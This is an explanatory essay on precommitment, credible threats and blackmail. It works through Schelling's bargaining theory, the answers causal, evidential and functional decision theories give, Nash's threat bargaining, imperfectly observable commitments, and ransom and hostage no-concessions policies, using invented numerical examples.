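# Precommitment, self-modification and the rational response to threats

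## Threats, commitments and the question in dispute

A precommitment is an act by which a person removes one of her own later choices or makes it too unattractive to take. It can benefit her because other people respond to it. For example, a buyer who visibly cannot raise her offer may get a lower price. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Schelling (1960) built a theory of bargaining and deterrence around this observation. It also applies to blackmail, since someone who could bind herself in advance never to pay would often receive no demand. Most people cannot do this, and theorists disagree over how such a person should respond once a blackmailer has written to her. She might pay, because paying is the smaller loss, or she might refuse, as though she had bound herself.

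A small example with invented numbers, in thousands of dollars, shows where they differ. A man has letters that would ruin a woman's reputation. He can keep quiet, which leaves both of them as they were, or he can write to her and demand 10. Writing costs him 1 in trouble and risk. If she refuses, he can publish the letters, which costs him another 4 because it exposes him to prosecution, or drop the matter at no further cost.

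| What happens | Threatener gets | Target gets |
|---|---|---|
| He stays silent | 0 | 0 |
| He threatens, she pays | +9 | −10 |
| He threatens, she refuses, he publishes | −5 | −50 |
| He threatens, she refuses, he drops it | −1 | 0 |

The two deal with each other once, both know the figures, nobody else will learn how she answered, and payment ends the matter. Real blackmailers come back for more, and a victim who pays may attract others. Those are good reasons to refuse, but any theory of rational choice can take them into account, so the case leaves them out.

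What the man sends is a threat in a fairly strict sense: a declared intention to harm someone unless they comply, where carrying it out would cost the threatener more than letting the matter drop. For Schelling the distinctive feature of such a threat is that its maker has no incentive to carry it out, either before the event or after. He suggested the word "warning" for the other case, in which the speaker would want to do the harmful thing anyway if the listener did not comply. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning; if he says he will shoot, he is making a threat. The wording of the message settles nothing. If a newspaper had offered the blackmailer 6 for the letters, publishing after a refusal would leave him 2 better off than dropping the matter, and the identical demand would be a warning. (Where threats end and hard but legitimate offers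 begin is a harder matter, and a disputed one.)

### Reasoning backwards from the last move

Game theorists test a threat by working backward from the last move, which here is the man's. If she refuses, he gets −5 for carrying out the threat and −1 for dropping it, so he drops it. She can predict this before she answers, so she refuses, which gets her 0 rather than the −10 she would get by paying. He can predict her refusal before he writes. With these payoffs, writing would get him −1 and silence 0, so he doesn't attempt the blackmail.

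Plans that pass this test form what game theorists call a subgame-perfect equilibrium. A subgame is whatever remains of a game from some point onwards, and each party's plan must be the best available in every subgame, including those that play never reaches. The more familiar Nash equilibrium requires only that neither party could gain by changing plan while the other's stays the same, and some bluffs meet that standard. Suppose he plans to write, and to publish if she refuses, while she plans to pay if he writes. Given her plan, he gets 9 by writing and 0 by staying silent. Given his, she loses 10 by paying and 50 by refusing. Neither can gain by switching alone, but she pays only because she expects him to publish if she refuses, which would leave him 4 worse off for no return. The Open Yale Courses lecture *Backward induction* covers an example of this type, in which a player believes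 a threat in equilibrium although it does not seem credible.

A threat or a refusal is credible, in the narrow sense used here, when its maker would have reason to carry it out when the time came. The blackmailer's threat is not credible because −5 is worse than −1, and the newspaper's offer would make it credible. How badly publication would hurt the woman doesn't matter, so long as it would hurt her more than paying. This conflicts with a common idea that a threat is convincing only if it would hurt the target more than the threatener. In the blackmail case, publication hurts her more than ten times as much as it hurts him, and he still has no reason to go through with it. Schelling challenged the idea with an example in which the threatener would lose more. A driver could extract something by threatening to smash an old car with a new one, provided the other driver believed him. Slantchev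 (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, a set of lecture notes on deterrence, also sets out to disprove the idea.

### Binding oneself

Threats work in practice partly because threateners find ways to make them credible. Slantchev sorts these into reducing one's own freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs, and manipulating risk. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a 2020 survey by Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, draws a similar distinction between "hard" devices, which remove options, and "soft" ones, which change the incentives for choosing among them. The blackmailer could use either. He might give the letters to an agent with irrevocable orders to publish unless the money arrives by Friday. Or he might deposit 5 with an associate who keeps it if he ever fails to publish after a refusal. Dropping the matter would then leave him with −6 and publishing with −5, so he would publish.

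With such a device in place, backward reasoning gives a different answer. He will publish if she refuses, so she compares −10 with −50 and pays. Since she will pay, he writes to her. The woman might have used a device of her own, such as a trust whose trustees may not release her money to a blackmailer, but she would have had to set it up early and let him know. Schelling observed that showing obstinacy or disbelief is useful only before the other side commits itself to the threat.

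Few people have a device of this sort ready. The woman needs a conditional commitment, one that fixes how she will respond if he writes. Dafoe and colleagues judge that one party acting alone typically finds conditional commitments much harder to construct than unconditional ones, probably because they bind that party to a more complicated pattern of behaviour. Schelling thought it remarkable that human institutions offer no simple, universal way to commit oneself.

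A person can also change herself instead of her options. Self-modification means changing one's decision procedure or goals so that one later chooses differently. A woman who trains herself until she cannot bring herself to give in to a blackmailer has modified herself, whereas the trust puts the money out of reach but leaves her reasoning as it was. The training would leave her with a disposition, a lasting tendency to act in a certain way. Other people may be able to detect this disposition, and it matters a good deal whether they do. Schelling discussed how a threatener might pretend to want revenge enough to outweigh the harm to himself, and remarked that this pretence probably comes most easily to people who really are vengeful.

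Both the trust and the training put a policy into effect. A policy is a rule for what to do in each possible situation, such as "if he writes, refuse; if he does not, do nothing". Refusing this particular letter is a single act. Much of the later argument concerns whether a rational person should choose between acts or between policies once the letter has arrived.

### Four ways of choosing

Suppose the letter has come, the man has made his threat credible, and the woman has neither bound nor modified herself. What she should do depends on the theory of rational choice. Under each of the main theories, she considers every available act, multiplies the value of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome if she took the act, adds up the results, and chooses the act with the highest total. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) explains that the theories differ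 in how they interpret "if she took the act".

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule of choosing the act with the best causal effects, given what is already settled. Someone following it evaluates an act by imagining that the act and its effects change while everything else stays fixed. The letter has already come, and nothing the woman does now can change that. Paying gets her −10 and refusing gets her −50, so she pays.

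Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule of choosing the act that would be the best news about how things are. An agent who follows it compares how well off she would expect to be on learning that she had done each act, given everything else she has learned. Since the woman has read the letter, learning that she will pay would mean a loss of 10, and learning that she will refuse would mean a loss of 50, so she pays under EDT too. EDT and CDT disagree in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take it alone, and has otherwise left it empty. Under EDT the agent takes only the opaque box, since one-boxers can expect $990,000 and two-boxers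 $11,000. Under CDT she takes both, because the prediction has already been made and the transparent box adds $1,000 whatever the opaque box contains.

Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory (FDT) as a rival to both. Under FDT, an agent chooses the output of her decision procedure that gives the best results wherever that procedure is run or accurately predicted. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) say that an FDT agent selects an output of her decision function, while an agent following the older theories selects a physical action. Two working calculators that add 6288 and 1048 will both show 7336, though neither affects the other. Similarly, a blackmailer who forecasts the woman's answer accurately has in effect gone through her reasoning before she did, so when she considers refusing, she should also consider that he would have foreseen it. If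 his forecasts are good enough, a follower of FDT refuses even after receiving the letter. She also takes only one box in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that they have no general method for establishing what depends on a decision procedure in this way, and they call this perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before she learned which situation she is in. The woman would think back to a time before any letter, compare "pay if he writes" with "refuse if he writes", and follow the better policy. Refusing isn't always better. Against a man who writes to everyone regardless and always publishes when they refuse, she loses 10 under the paying policy and 50 under the refusing one. Updatelessness overlaps with FDT, since a follower of FDT who has read the letter still considers that a different answer might have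 kept it from being sent. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of their theory in which the agent chooses among whole policies, though they say the difference matters only in certain dilemmas with several agents.

### Three questions

Discussions of blackmail tend to run together three questions about the power to bind oneself:

1. Does having the power change what people get?
2. Does having or lacking it change what a target should do once a threat has reached her?
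3. Does it bear on which theory of rational choice is correct?

A person can consistently answer yes to the question about outcomes and no to the question about action. A follower of CDT, for example, agrees that the power to bind herself is valuable. If she had visibly bound herself to refuse before the man wrote, writing would have brought him −1 or −5 and silence 0, so he would have left her alone. She would now have 0 instead of −10, so the device would have been worth up to 10 to her. But she had no device, and now that the letter has come, she can only choose between −10 and −50. Similarly, the owner of a burnt house may wish she had bought insurance, but it would still be foolish for her to spend money as if she were going to receive a payout.

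Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case they call the Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer can start a program that will publish material costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each unless the victim wires her $1,000 within a day. She cannot stop the program once it is running. She can perfectly predict whether the victim will pay, and she starts the program only if the victim will. Followers of causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT) pay, though they would also have paid beforehand for a binding commitment to refuse. These choices are consistent because the commitment would have changed what the blackmailer did, whereas refusing after the program has started only causes the publication.

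Yudkowsky and Soares still think the two answers should go together. They argue that if it is rational to precommit to something, it is also rational to behave, predictably, as though one had. Predictability matters most here because a blackmailer may well write on the strength of a forecast about how his target will answer, whereas a fire does not depend on a forecast of how the owner will spend her money afterwards. If the blackmailer does rely on such a forecast, her readiness to refuse without being bound could have protected her much as the trust would have. A causal theorist can accept this and still hold that, now the letter has arrived, refusing costs her 40 more than paying. The disagreement is therefore partly factual, about how well threateners predict their targets, and partly about whether a prediction already made should count in a choice she makes now.

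The question about theories involves a further premise, that a correct decision theory would endorse its own use. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this premise and object that CDT fails the test, since its followers would, given the chance, modify themselves to stop using it in future dilemmas. They note that some causal theorists accept this result and see nothing wrong with it. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz traces Yudkowsky and Soares's case to the idea that a pattern of behaviour is rational to the extent that it is good for the agent. By that measure, a woman whom blackmailers avoid, and who keeps her 0, is behaving more rationally than the woman who loses 10. Someone who rejects the measure can reply that blackmailers happen to target people who respond sensibly to threats, and that this is the blackmailers' doing and not a fault in the response. One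 can also hold it against CDT that its followers would want to be rid of it, while doubting that anyone has yet found the right replacement, and still think that the woman with the letter in front of her should pay.

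## How the power to bind changes a bargain

Causal theorists and their critics agree that the power to bind oneself can change what people get out of a negotiation. Schelling gave the standard account of how it does so in an article, *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became the second chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict*. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* he recalled that he had the idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he kept seeing it in practice.

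Schelling's main example is a house sale. The house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, the seller knows this, and the seller would accept a good deal less. Both prefer any price in between to no sale, so if either insists on a price, the other can expect him to give way in the end. The buyer solves this problem by making an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $16,500, the house would now cost him $21,500, more than it is worth to him, so he would walk away. A seller who sees the bet can take $16,000 or keep the house. The bet gets the buyer the house for $16,000 because it makes him worse off at any higher price.

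Schelling concluded that in bargaining "weakness is often strength". A man who threatens to stab himself on someone's porch unless he is given $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot. A government too weak to collect taxes may receive aid that donors would refuse a stronger one.

Schelling himself pointed out a flaw in the bet. The seller can offer the third party a small sum to release the buyer, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if he refuses. The third party collects nothing if the house sells at $16,000, so he has reason to agree. The blackmailer who deposits 5 with an associate has the same problem. Once the woman has refused, the associate gets nothing if the blackmailer publishes, so he would do better to release him for a fee of 2. The blackmailer would then not publish and would end up with −3, which is better than the −5 he gets by publishing. If the woman foresees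 this, she has no reason to fear the deposit. Schelling suggested betting with too many people to bring into the negotiation, or dealing with a firm whose business depends on its reputation for never renegotiating.

### Giving up the power to concede

A bargainer can also send someone who lacks the authority to concede. The house buyer might be an agent whose board has authorised no more than $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. American officials negotiating under a statute are in a similar position if everyone can see that Congress will not reconvene in time to change it. Schelling interpreted some union tactics in the same way. Union leaders who want $2 an hour and expect an offer of $1.60 stir up their members until the leaders would lose their posts if they settled for less than $2. He called this only a plausible purpose, since an observer can seldom tell whether the tactic was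 used deliberately or by accident.

Sometimes a delegate helps because his incentives differ from those of the person he represents. A motorist who threatens to sue over minor damage is not very convincing, but his insurance company is more convincing because it has a reputation to protect in later claims.

Targets can use the same tactic. If a police officer carries numbered tickets that he cannot erase, and writes down the licence number before he speaks to the driver, the driver gains nothing by threatening him. Some trucks carry a sign saying that the driver does not control the lock and alarm. Time locks on bank vaults serve much the same purpose, since a clerk cannot open the vault even if a robber threatens him.

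Burning one's bridges means making it impossible to retreat. Stationing a small force of troops with no means of escape makes a promise of full resistance more believable, even if the force is too small to win. Schelling compared such moves to the legal doctrine of the "last clear chance", which concerns who was last able to prevent an accident. The tactic is to leave that chance to one's opponent and make sure he knows he has it. If one driver speeds up until he can no longer stop, and a second driver realises this, the second has to yield.

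Another method is to cut off communication. A kidnapper cannot collect a ransom if he cannot reach the family. Schelling suggested a law confining all of a victim's friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred, though he admitted this was perhaps impractical. The woman with the letters would be safer if the man knew that no message could reach her. But if his agent already had orders to publish on Friday, her leaving town would guarantee publication.

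*Learning to Make Strategic Moves* (Poulsen, 2007) tested whether people see the value of not receiving a message. Pairs of participants at the University of Copenhagen had 100 points to divide. Player A named a demand, then player B named one, and both got nothing if the demands totalled more than 100. If B sees A's demand first, A can ask for nearly everything, because B would rather have the remainder than nothing. If A knows that B will not look, neither can exploit the other's knowledge, and an even split is the natural result. B should therefore choose not to look if A can observe that choice, and otherwise look.

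Over 15 rounds the participants learned to do both. Players in B's role took considerably longer to learn to avoid the information than to gather it, which Poulsen attributed to people's habit of seeing information as good to have. So people can discover the advantage of binding themselves, but it does not come naturally.

### Committing to an act and committing to a response

The house buyer commits himself to an act, offering $16,000 and no more, and this gives him what he would have gained by moving first. A threatener has to commit himself to a rule that ties his act to the other person's. If the blackmailer bound himself to publish whatever the woman did, or to keep quiet whatever she did, she would have no reason to pay. He gains only by binding himself to publish if she refuses and to keep quiet if she pays.

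Schelling used a small game between two players, North and East, to show how committing to a fixed move differs from committing to a conditional one. North is considering a move that would benefit him at East's expense, and East could respond with a move that hurts them both. North gets his way whichever of them moves first, and also if East commits in advance to a fixed move. East can stop him only by committing to make the harmless move if North holds back and the damaging one if North does not.

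The blackmailer's rule includes a promise not to publish the letters if the woman pays. In the original example he has no reason to break this promise, because he would lose 4 and gain nothing by publishing after she had paid. Once the newspaper offers him 6 for the letters, he no longer needs to bind himself to publish if she refuses, but he would also gain 2 by selling them after she had paid. A woman who saw this would refuse to pay unless he could hand over the letters or otherwise bind himself to silence.

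Promises can be hard to make believable even when both sides want them. A kidnapper may want to release his prisoner, and the prisoner may want to promise not to inform on him, but neither can find a way to make the promise credible. Schelling suggested that the prisoner confess to something he could be blackmailed for, or commit such an act in front of the kidnapper. The kidnapper could then expose him if he informed, which gives the prisoner a reason to keep his promise.

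The power to make binding promises can also expose a person to threats. Suppose the woman has no cash, and the blackmailer has a credible threat. He can gain by demanding a signed promise to pay next year only if that promise would be enforceable. Schelling made a similar point about the secret ballot, which protects voters who fear coercion but hinders those who would like to sell their votes.

Later theorists studied when commitment is safe for the person making it. In *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies*, von Stengel and Zamir (2004) considered a leader who commits to a mixed strategy, a set of probabilities for her possible acts, before the other player picks his best reply. They found that she does at least as well as in the equilibria of the game where both move at once. But in *The Limits of Commitment*, Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier showed that a leader with a restricted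 set of commitments can get less than her worst payoff from moving simultaneously.

### The blackmail case under each pattern of power

In the table below, binding takes no money or effort, and each party's device is strong enough to determine what that party will do. The other party sees the device in every row except the last.

| Who can bind | What happens | Threatener gets | Target gets |
|---|---|---|---|
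| Neither | He stays silent | 0 | 0 |
| Only the target | He stays silent | 0 | 0 |
| Only the threatener | He binds himself and writes, she pays | +9 | −10 |
| Both, and she commits first | He stays silent | 0 | 0 |
| Both, and he commits first | He writes, she pays | +9 | −10 |
| Both, and each commits in ignorance of the other | He writes, she refuses, he publishes | −5 | −50 |

If neither the man nor the woman can bind themselves, his threat is not credible and he does not write. If only she can, nothing changes, because she would have refused anyway. If only he can, she loses 10. A way to bind herself is therefore worth having only if he can bind himself, and it can save her the whole 10 if she uses it in time.

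The woman's device is harder to build than the man's. His has to outweigh only the 4 he would lose by publishing, so a forfeit of 5 is enough if he can rule out renegotiation. Hers has to outweigh 40, the gap between paying and exposure. If she signed a contract that took 30 from her whenever she paid a blackmailer, she would lose 40 if she paid and 50 if she were exposed. She would still pay, so the man would still write, and she would lose four times as much as she would have without the contract.

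When both sides can bind themselves, the outcome depends on who commits first and on whether the other finds out. Schelling imagined a society in which the words "cross my heart" make any offer binding. If a house buyer says "$16,000, cross my heart" before the seller can say "$19,000, cross my heart", the buyer wins. If they negotiate by post, each may sign his letter before the other's arrives, in which case there is no sale.

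Blackmail can go wrong in the same way. If the woman signs her trust deed on the same day the man gives his agent irrevocable orders, she cannot pay and he cannot stop the publication. Both would now like to undo the commitments, but each would prefer to undo the other's. Schelling noted that this prospect gives each of them some reason not to commit in the first place. How they should weigh it is a hard problem.

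### Nash's model of bargaining with threats

In the blackmail example the demand is fixed at 10, but parties often haggle, which raises the question of how much a threat is worth. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, the mathematician John Nash (1953) answered it by extending his earlier theory of bargaining to cases in which threats can play a role. Each party first chooses a threat, which he must carry out if the talks fail. Knowing both threats, the parties then state their demands. If the demands are compatible, both parties get what they asked for, and if not, the threats take effect. In an earlier RAND paper of the same title, Nash (1950) had derived a solution in two ways, from axioms about what a solution should look like and from a model of the negotiation.

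Suppose two parties have 100 to divide, and they can transfer money freely and value it equally. Without threats, both get 0 if they fail to agree, and they split the money evenly. Rasmusen (2020) notes in *Back to Bargaining Basics* that Nash's 1950 theory and a later model by Ariel Rubinstein justify that even split in different ways.

Now let t1 and t2 be what players 1 and 2 would get if the talks failed. Reaching agreement is worth 100 − t1 − t2 more to the pair than failing. Each gets his failure payoff plus half of this gain, so player 1 gets

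t1 + (100 − t1 − t2)/2 = (100 + t1 − t2)/2

and player 2 gets (100 + t2 − t1)/2.

Suppose player 1 has a threat that would make him lose 10 and player 2 lose 50, so t1 is −10 and t2 is −50. Player 1 gets (100 − 10 + 50)/2 = 70 and player 2 gets 30, though nobody carries out the threat. Player 1's share rises by half a unit for each unit of loss he threatens to impose on player 2, and falls by half a unit for each unit he would lose himself. In this model, whether the threat would hurt player 2 more than player 1 affects how much player 1 can get, but it still has no bearing on whether his threat is credible.

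If player 2 has an equally damaging threat, each player would lose 60 without an agreement, and the split returns to 50:50. Only the difference between t1 and t2 affects the shares, so a choice of threat that helps one player always hurts the other, however much their interests otherwise align.

We can price the letters by the same reasoning. Once the man has written, the two are bargaining over a possible payment from her to him, rather than dividing a sum. If the talks fail and he has to publish, he loses another 4 and she loses 50. An agreement therefore saves them 54 in total, half of which is 27. Adding 27 to his −4 gives a payment of 23, more than twice the 10 in the example.

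These results depend on Nash's assumption that threats bind. Without that assumption, player 1 must decide after talks fail whether to spend 10 on hurting someone who has already turned him down, and he won't. Failure then leaves both players with 0, so the split goes back to 50:50, and the payment for the letters falls from 23 to nothing. Player 1 keeps an advantage only if he would want to do the harmful thing anyway. If it brought him 5 and still cost player 2 the same 50, he would get 77.5 without binding himself, but his statement would be a warning rather than a threat.

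Theorists of the time tended to pass over this assumption. Myerson (2009) writes in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* that most work on games in the 1950s dealt with the totals that groups of players could secure by cooperating, and left out much of the timing and information that Schelling's examples depend on. The economist Reinhard Selten remarked in 1964 that the general cooperative approach had assumed away the problems of commitment that Schelling raised. Selten went on to help build the theory of games played in sequence, which includes the method of checking a threat by reasoning backwards. He and John Harsanyi later credited Schelling with first pointing out how much depends on whether players can make firm commitments.

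### Commitments that the other side may not see

If the blackmailer has never heard of the woman's trust, it leaves her worse off than having no trust, because he still writes to her, she cannot pay, and he publishes. Schelling said throughout that a commitment has to reach the other party, but he did not ask what happens when communication is slightly unreliable. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the other party observes eliminates the advantage of committing first.

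Huck and Müller (1998) built a game to test this reasoning in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*. A leader chooses S or C, and then a follower chooses between the same two options. The payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's first.

| | Follower chooses S | Follower chooses C |
|---|---|---|
| Leader chooses S | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader chooses C | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

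The follower does best to match the leader's choice. If she sees that choice, he picks S, she matches it, and he gets 4.80 instead of the 3.20 he would get from C. But she might instead see a signal that is wrong one time in a hundred. If she is then certain that he has chosen S, she will treat a contrary signal as an error and play S anyway, so he can switch to C and get 6.40. C is therefore the only choice she can be certain of in equilibrium. When she is certain of C, she plays C whatever the signal, and he can do no better than to play C himself. Both would also have played C if they had moved at the same time.

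The argument also applies to blackmail if the woman's trust costs 1 to set up, the man can bind himself, and his inquiries about her are wrong one time in a hundred. If he is certain that she has a trust, he stays silent regardless of the results of his inquiries, so she could save the 1 by not setting it up. If he is certain that she has none, he writes to her regardless of the results, and having a trust would increase her loss from 10 to 51. On Bagwell's reasoning, she goes without the trust and pays him.

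Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens replied in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1997) that this conclusion depends on considering only pure strategies, in which players do not randomise. They showed that Bagwell's game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which players do randomise, and that its outcome is close to that of perfect observation when the noise is small. In the game above with 1% noise, the leader plays S 99% of the time. The follower always believes a signal of S, and after a signal of C she still plays S a little under half the time. She now learns something from the signal, because a signal of C is equally likely to be right or wrong.

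In the corresponding equilibrium, the woman with the letters does almost as well as if the man could observe her perfectly. Her expected loss is about 1.05, compared with 1 under perfect observation. She sets up the trust about 99.4% of the time. If the man finds no sign of a trust, the chance that one exists anyway is 9 in 14, which makes writing and silence equally good for him, and he writes about one time in nine. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, reached a more general result for games with many leaders and followers. Except in games with special coincidences in the payoffs, at least one outcome that passes the backward test without noise is nearly preserved when the noise is small.

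Observation may also cost something. In *The Fragility of Commitment*, a 2013 paper, John Morgan and Felix Várdy found that in many standard games even a small cost of looking makes the leader's commitment worthless. A follower who is sure what she would see has no reason to pay to look, and if she doesn't look, the leader gains nothing by committing. But in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, Pelosse (2024) found that a contest where the follower can buy a more or less precise signal has an equilibrium that preserves the full value of commitment. The theory therefore doesn't settle whether commitment keeps its value, since small changes in how observation works, or in which equilibrium the players settle on, reverse the answer.

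Huck and Müller tested the question in a laboratory with 120 economics undergraduates in Berlin, divided equally among versions of their game with no noise, 1% noise and 10% noise. Each student played five rounds for money and never met the same opponent twice. In the noisy versions, the leader hid his choice inside an envelope and drew one of a hundred numbered chips, which determined whether the signal written on the outside was true. Another 22 people played ten rounds with 10% noise.

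| Version | Leaders choosing S in the first round | Leaders choosing S in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| No noise, five rounds | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% noise, five rounds | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% noise, five rounds | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10% noise, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

If Bagwell's result described their behaviour, the leaders in the noisy versions should have drifted towards C. They did the opposite. Only with 10% noise and no experience did most of them begin there. Huck and Müller explain the drift towards S by what the followers did: they simply took the signal to be the truth. Across the noisy versions, followers saw a signal of S 212 times and answered with C only 16 times. Leaders learned this and made use of it. (The lack of any such trend without noise may reflect boredom, since several leaders there switched away from S for no visible reason.)

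The leaders' behaviour fit the mixed equilibrium of van Damme and Hurkens fairly well, but after play had settled, followers saw a signal of C too rarely for a good test of their half of it. Morgan and Várdy's theoretical work is consistent with the followers' behaviour, since commitment regains its value in their model when the players are less than fully rational. This is decent evidence that people can profit from a commitment that others see imperfectly. It is weaker evidence about blackmail, because the students committed themselves to acts rather than conditional responses, knew the exact error rate, and had several rounds to learn how others would react.

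## The case for negotiating when one cannot bind oneself

Suppose the woman with the letters never set up a trust or trained herself to refuse, and the man's demand has now arrived. The argument that she should pay has five premises:

1. The man has made his threat and will publish if she refuses.
2. Nothing she does now can change whether he made it.
3. Paying costs her less than publication would.
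4. No later threat depends on how she answers this one.
5. She should choose the act that leaves her best off, given what is already settled.

So she should pay 10 rather than lose 50, or pay less if she can persuade him to accept less. The conclusion follows from the premises, and people who reject it disagree about which premise is wrong.

She can seldom be sure whether the man will really publish. Let q be the chance that he publishes if she refuses, and s the chance that he publishes even if she pays. Her expected loss is 50q if she refuses and 10 + 50s if she pays, so she does better to pay whenever q exceeds s by more than 20 percentage points. If she is sure he will keep quiet once paid, she should pay even if she thinks there is only a 25% chance that he would publish after a refusal. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that he will publish after taking her money, she should pay only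 if she is more than 70% sure that he would publish after a refusal.

Other people deny that paying is the smaller loss, because they count harm to third parties. In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, Jenkins (2018) suggests thinking of a ransom paid to terrorists as the number of AK-47s it would buy. Governments and large companies usually deny the fourth premise, since they expect more threats and believe future threateners are watching. Causal decision theory (CDT) can accommodate both objections. A causal theorist who thought that paying 10 now would bring five more demands of the same size would also refuse, since paying 60 in total is worse than losing 50.

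Updateless agents and followers of functional decision theory (FDT) reject the fifth premise because they think she should give the answer she would have committed herself to give. A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) would word the premise differently but still pay.

The argument is strongest when a private person faces a threatener who will never notice her answer. Ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files and demands money for the key, comes close. Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova (2017), in *Economic Analysis of Ransomware*, assume that the most a victim would pay depends on how much she values her files and how far she trusts the criminals. Someone with files worth $500 who trusts them will pay up to $500, while someone with files worth $1,000 who expects nothing back will pay nothing. They estimate that about 65% of victims who paid the operators of Cryptolocker,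 a strain discovered in 2013, recovered their files. At that rate, a victim without a backup would be justified in paying up to $325 for files worth $500. In a 2016 survey of UK users, 26% of victims said they had paid.

Criminals who infect thousands of computers will not change their plans because one victim refuses to pay. But they set the ransom according to how many victims will pay at each price, and if nobody paid they would have no business. So even if each victim is right that her own payment makes no difference, victims as a group may be worse off than if everyone had refused. This is the usual argument for a law against paying, and it is consistent with all five premises as they apply to a single victim.

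### How much to pay

The argument limits what the woman should pay but doesn't determine the price. If the man has bound himself to publish unless they reach some agreement, she gains from any price below 50. She might use one of Schelling's devices and send a lawyer with authority to spend no more than 3. But if the man has bound himself to insist on the full 10, he will publish when the lawyer can't pay it.

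Reinhard Selten modelled this risk in a 1976 study of kidnapping. *Understanding Ransom Kidnapping and Its Duration* (Detotto, McCannon and Vannini, 2012) traces the game theory of kidnapping to that work. In Selten's model, a kidnapper demands a ransom, the family makes an offer, and the kidnapper then releases or kills the hostage. Killing brings him no money and a heavier sentence if the police catch him, so a rational kidnapper would release the hostage whatever the offer. Selten assumed that the kidnapper might still act irrationally and kill the hostage if the offer fell short of the demand. The probability of this is a, a number less than 1, if the family offers nothing, and it falls linearly to zero as the offer rises to the full ransom.

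Suppose, leaving aside the chance of capture, that the family would pay up to 90 to save the hostage, a is one-half, and the kidnapper demands 30. Paying in full costs 30. Offering 20 leaves a one-in-six chance that he kills the hostage, for an average loss of about 32, and offering nothing leaves an even chance, for an average loss of 45. So the family pays in full. If he demanded 60, the family's best offer would be only 15, with a 37.5% chance that he would kill the hostage and get nothing, so he does better to demand 30. In general, the most he can demand and still be paid in full is a/(1 + a) of the most the family would pay, which is always less than half.

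The kidnapper's threat works here because he might carry it out against his own interest. That possibility is enough to make paying the better choice for the family, even though they know that a rational kidnapper would be bluffing.

### Governments that say they will never negotiate

Many governments announce in advance that they will make no concessions to hostage-takers, reasoning that people who expect to gain nothing will stop taking hostages. Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, used a simple game to work out when a government would want to bind itself to such a policy.

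In *Terrorism & game theory*, Sandler and Arce (2003) describe a game in which the government first decides how much to spend on protection, which determines how likely a hostage-taking mission is to fail. The terrorists then decide whether to attack. If they attack and succeed, the government either meets their demands or refuses. When the government declares its policy, it doesn't yet know how much it would lose by refusing, because that depends on whom the terrorists capture.

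In symbols, let f be the chance that the mission fails and c the chance that the government concedes once the terrorists hold hostages. Let G be what a concession is worth to them, R what they get out of a refusal, and L what a failed mission costs them. They attack if

(1 − f)[cG + (1 − c)R] − fL > 0.

The government can influence f by spending and c by binding itself. R is negative for a group that wants only money or prisoners, since it loses by holding hostages without getting either, but R can be positive for a group that may value the publicity.

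In this invented example, f is 40%, G is 30 and L is 10. The government loses 20 if it concedes. If it refuses, it loses 10 when the hostages are of ordinary importance, which happens 60% of the time, and 50 when they include someone the public cannot bear to lose. After the capture, the government chooses the smaller loss, so it concedes in the 40% of cases where the hostages include such a person. One group gets −5 from a refusal and another, which wants publicity, gets +10. The table shows whether each group attacks and the government's average loss, excluding its spending on protection.

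| | Government free to concede | Government bound to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Group that wants concessions only | Attacks; government loses 8.4 | Does not attack; government loses 0 |
| Group that also wants publicity | Attacks; government loses 8.4 | Attacks; government loses 15.6 |

A government would gladly bind itself not to negotiate with the group that wants only concessions. Doing so with the other group nearly doubles the government's losses, because that group attacks anyway and the government can no longer make concessions to free the important hostages. It could still deter that group by spending more on protection, but more than half of missions would have to fail if the government is bound, and more than 64% if it is not. If the terrorists value even a failed mission, for instance as martyrdom, no amount of protection will deter them.

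The declaration alone changes none of these figures. If the government loses a further k in embarrassment by breaking its word, its total loss from conceding is 20 + k, and it still concedes when the important hostage is taken unless k exceeds 30. Economists call a plan time-inconsistent when its maker will want to abandon it once the time comes to carry it out. Sandler and Arce give two examples of governments that had long said they would not make such concessions. The Reagan administration traded arms for the release of Benjamin Weir, Lawrence Jenco and David Jacobsen in 1985 and 1986, and Israel was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren whom terrorists seized at Maalot in 1974.

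According to Sandler and Arce, whether the declaration deters terrorists depends on four assumptions. The terrorists must believe it, the government must know beforehand how much it will lose by refusing, the terrorists must gain only from concessions, and protection must be good enough to prevent successful missions. Sandler and Arce find all four doubtful in practice and conclude that a government would need something like a constitutional amendment or a heavy penalty to stop itself from reneging. The example suggests that one condition can partly make up for another, since a modest risk of failure is enough to deter a group that gains nothing from a refusal.

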